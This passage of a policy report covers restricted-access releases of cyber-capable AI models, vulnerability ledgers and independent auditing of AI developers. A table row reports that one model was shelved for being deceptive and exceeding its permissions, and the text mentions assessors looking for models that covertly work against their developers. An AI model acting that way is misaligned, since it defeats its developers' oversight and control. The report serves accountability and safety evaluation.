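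The launch also allows a rough test of what the restricted model adds. On Anthropic's collection of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 to customers for everyday work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points out a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models perform about equally on its other evaluations. But an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the bugs it confirmed from Mythos were missed by every other leading model it tried.

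The restricted model seems modestly better at finding flaws than a model that Anthropic already sells, which helps explain why the company now lets the public use Fable for that purpose. The comparison provides little evidence about writing exploits, which Fable 5.2 is still not allowed to do.

Some evidence also suggests that even Mozilla, one of the best-equipped partners, has not run out of flaws to fix during its head start. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that each round of work on Firefox with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

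The next table gives the likely part that cyber risk played in each decision.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Did cyber risk drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | It determined what Anthropic blocked; its part in the timing is unclear |
| 12 June | US government restricts both models | Apparently, though the order gave no details |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | Yes, after new safeguards and tests |
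| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Yes |
| Early September | Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 users look for flaws | Partly; customers had also complained |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | It determined the safeguards; OpenAI judged them sufficient |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Not mainly; the model was deceptive and exceeded its permissions |
| 5 November | OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber and widens GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes for the limit; the reason for widening is unclear |
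| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | It explains why there are two versions, but not the timing |

### The precedent of GPT-2

Sceptics of Glasswing often recall GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI in February 2019 called too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. According to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*, the company published a small version that month, a medium one in May and larger ones in August and November. With the November release, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The article raises the question of whether Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei was then OpenAI's vice president of research, had reused a marketing method.

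The prediction about GPT-2 looks exaggerated in hindsight but, as with the releases of 2026, the outcome is ambiguous. The danger may never have been serious, or the nine months before the full release may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI had set no measurable condition for the full release that could show which explanation is right.

GPT-2 is also a poor guide to what restriction can achieve in cybersecurity. Delaying its release gave defenders much less to do than Glasswing's participants had, because no software patch can protect readers from fake news. The evidence of danger was weaker too, since OpenAI was guessing how people might use fluent text, whereas government testers had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated network. Finally, OpenAI could not take back GPT-2's parameters after publishing them, while Anthropic shut off Fable 5 on the day the government ordered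 it to.

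## What evidence must outsiders be able to check?

The companies that run controlled-access programmes choose the members, hold the records of what members do, and decide what to publish. They can also benefit from the claims they make. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release advertises its abilities, and a report that defenders used it well supports the decision to restrict it. Such claims may still be true. Government testers confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview could attack simulated networks, but software maintainers often rated its findings as less serious than Claude had. These outsiders could check the claims because they had access to the model or its findings.

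Project Glasswing's partners know a good deal about how useful the model was, but their interests could bias what they report. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Partners received free credits, must pay for further use once these run out, and may hope for early access to the next model. Anthropic also hired the security firms that confirm Claude's findings. Critics can have commercial interests too. VulnCheck, which has examined Anthropic's figures most closely, sells its own data on vulnerabilities.

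Anthropic sets a stricter standard for organisations that assess its risks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, Amazon and Google could supply data for an evaluation of Glasswing but could not conduct one.

### How Anthropic's ledger works

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. The ledger has to let outsiders check the findings later without telling attackers now where the unpatched flaws are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes the procedure:

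1. Anthropic records a finding in a structured document. This includes the project, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and any severity ratings so far.
2. A standard formula called SHA-3-512 turns the document into a hash of 128 characters. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work out the document from the hash or write a different document that matches it.
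3. Anthropic adds the hash to the ledger with a commitment date.
4. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, and publishes the original document.
6. Anyone can then run the formula on the document and compare the result with the earlier hash.

A match proves that the details were fixed by the time the hash became public, so Anthropic could not have rewritten a vague finding afterwards to fit somebody else's discovery. But the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and, according to the dashboard, can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when somebody independent saved a copy of the ledger, so an evaluator should save one at every update.

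A matching hash proves much less about a finding's value. A severity rating committed to in May may still be wrong. The hash also doesn't show that Claude found the flaw first, since someone else may already have reported it privately, or that users have installed the patch.

The ledger also doesn't show which model made a finding, because the listed contents of each document don't include the model's name. The dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview with those from other Claude models, some of them public, so even an error-free ledger could not show that defenders needed the restricted model. Anthropic could easily fix this by adding the model's name and version to each document.

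Most candidate findings are not in the ledger, which in November had about one entry for every five candidates. Anthropic chooses which findings to enter. It never removes a hash, so it can't quietly delete a finding that turned out badly, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. Until Anthropic publishes the document behind each hash, outsiders can't tell whether the hash stands for a serious flaw, a mistake or nothing.

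### VulnCheck's complaints, and what Anthropic has corrected

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's other figures in June and again in September. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity called it a meaningful first step but found that it had not changed in almost three weeks and that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still undisclosed. By September, Garrity had found further discrepancies and suspected that Anthropic was using AI to compile the ledger and reviewing the results too little.

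The next table compares the main complaints with the ledger of 2 November.

| Complaint | Month | Position on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger omits CVE-2026-4747, the one CVE record named in Anthropic's first Glasswing report | June | Corrected |
| Only 14 entries give a CVE number, although every revealed flaw has one | June | Improved; Anthropic lists 95 public CVE records out of 230 issued |
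| Severity ratings come without the measurements behind them | June and September | Not corrected |
| Anthropic has updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the reveal dates are misleading | September | Partly corrected; updates followed on 2 October and 2 November |
| The separate lists of CVE records and GitHub advisories are shorter than the totals in the main ledger (70 against 82, and 49 against 77) | September | Partly explained; the lists leave out records that the issuer has not yet published |
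| The dashboard counts 421 patched findings, but the ledger shows 202 | September | Not mentioned in Anthropic's list of corrections |

The last mismatch matters most because patches are the best available measure of what the search achieved. In September, 219 of the patches Anthropic counted did not appear as fixes in the ledger.

A deliberate delay may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's policy has been to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the ledger marks a finding as fixed only after that wait, and maintainers produce about 22 patches a week, the ledger would be missing roughly 140 fixes at any time. That would account for about two-thirds of the gap.

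Anthropic now lists its corrections, including the removal of duplicates that lowered its count of reports in November. Publishing a correction that makes the company look less productive is a sign of good faith. But outsiders could not have found the duplicates from the hashes, because two descriptions of the same flaw in different words have unrelated hashes.

Outsiders will soon be able to check findings earlier, though maintainers will have less time to fix the flaws. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the normal disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. The new policy also keeps an ambiguity that Garrity criticised in June. Anthropic aims to share details as soon as a patch is out, but also to wait (now 30 days) before publishing "full technical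 details".

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence about its programme, including internal test scores for each access tier, a count of approved organisations and workspaces, and the V8 case, which has a CVE number that anyone can look up.

The V8 case is good evidence that the model can find a serious flaw, and outsiders can check it more fully than an unrevealed hash. However, OpenAI chose the case, so it is weak evidence of what members usually achieve. The other figures measure what members could do and how many had access. Evaluators can't use them to work out how many flaws members reported or what share maintainers fixed, though they can work out both for Anthropic's open-source search. Anthropic's ledger leaves out what Glasswing's partners found in their own code, so evaluators can't use it to measure members' results either.

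### Who can look inside the companies?

The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, have measured what the models can do, sometimes before release. CAISI also examined Fable 5's safeguards. These tests did not cover who was using the restricted models or what those users had fixed. AISI's access depends on the developer, and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release.

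Since October, Anthropic has given deeper access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

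METR's access excludes customer data, which presumably includes records of what Glasswing's members did with the model. METR could perhaps examine how Anthropic vets applicants or looks for misuse, but it could not check the results against members' activity. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

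OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is monitoring training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these tasks concerns Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

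Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may interview. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI must approve its staff and decides on each request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can therefore see where OpenAI limited the investigation, which a developer's own report rarely shows.

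These assessors could extend their work to the access programmes, but they would need more time than outside investigators have had. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who examined OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or lacked important details.

### A minimum report

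The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities. Companies therefore choose their own measures and can change them from one announcement to the next. A controlled-access programme should publish at least the following.

| Item | What to publish | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|---|
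| Criteria | Before launch: the programme's goal, the admission rules and the conditions for widening access | Whether the developer changed its standard after seeing the results |
| Applicants | Numbers admitted, refused and waiting, by type of organisation, with dates; refusals later reversed | Who was left out, and for how long |
| Model and spending | Model version, active safeguards, credits used and staff time | Whether better results came from the model or from a bigger search |
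| Findings | Totals for each stage from candidate to patch, without duplicates, separately for each model and for members' own code | How many findings were real, new and repaired |
| Patch times | Share of all reported flaws patched within 30, 60 and 90 days; estimates of installation | Whether repairs reached users before attackers caught up |
| Misuse | Confirmed cases, how long each lasted, and the share of sessions monitored | Whether a low count means little misuse or little monitoring |
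| Comparison group | The same results for similar organisations without access, chosen in advance | What access added |

Anthropic already publishes much of the information in the findings row for its own open-source search. Most of the other entries are counts that a developer should have anyway. The comparison group takes the most work because organisations without access have little reason to share their records. A developer could ask qualified applicants to share theirs while they wait for access.

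Gaps in the membership record have already affected research. Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms, which ran to the end of May, treated Oracle as a firm without access. But Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, noted in a disclaimer on 23 May that Anthropic's announcement the day before had named Oracle as a partner. Oracle's disclosures more than doubled that spring, so counting it in the wrong group probably made access look less useful than it was. A dated list of members, even one visible only to approved researchers, would have prevented the mistake.

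### What has to stay secret, and how an auditor could see it

Some of the evidence would help attackers, such as details of unpatched flaws and the exact rules that trigger a misuse alert. A thief could use a full list of members to choose which accounts to target. Members' sessions contain their private code, and their applications contain identity documents. A developer can still publish totals.

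An auditor can check the totals against the secret records on the developer's premises, without taking copies. Outside reviewers already see some withheld material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version left out, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

The ledger would make such an audit easier. An auditor could pick 100 unrevealed hashes at random, ask Anthropic for the documents behind them, recompute the hashes and try to reproduce the flaws, all without making any flaw public. If all 100 passed, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unrevealed entries were faulty. Anthropic could not prepare a flattering selection because it would not know which hashes the auditor would pick.

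Random samples of sessions are a poor way to check for misuse because misuse is rare. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including one. The auditor could instead run 50 staged attacks from approved accounts without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 40 of them, its detection rate would be about 80%, and four reported cases of real misuse would suggest a true number of about five. The true number could be higher, since real attackers may hide better than the auditor. This test needs no access to customers' data, and it works even for members whose sessions the developer doesn't keep.

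The auditor also has to be free to publish the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument has some force for training methods, but hardly any for the number of defenders a company refused or the share of reported flaws still open after 90 days.

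Some redactions will be justified, so the contract should require the auditor to say where they occurred and how they affected the conclusions. Apollo has agreed a similar rule for interviews at OpenAI. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An auditor of an access programme could do the same with evidence about unpatched flaws, though a government body would be more independent than the developer's own board.

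*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable if an auditor finds a way to take over members' accounts, since publishing it at once would invite attacks. The delay should have a fixed limit, as it does for software flaws, and should not apply to findings that nobody could exploit, such as a low patch rate.
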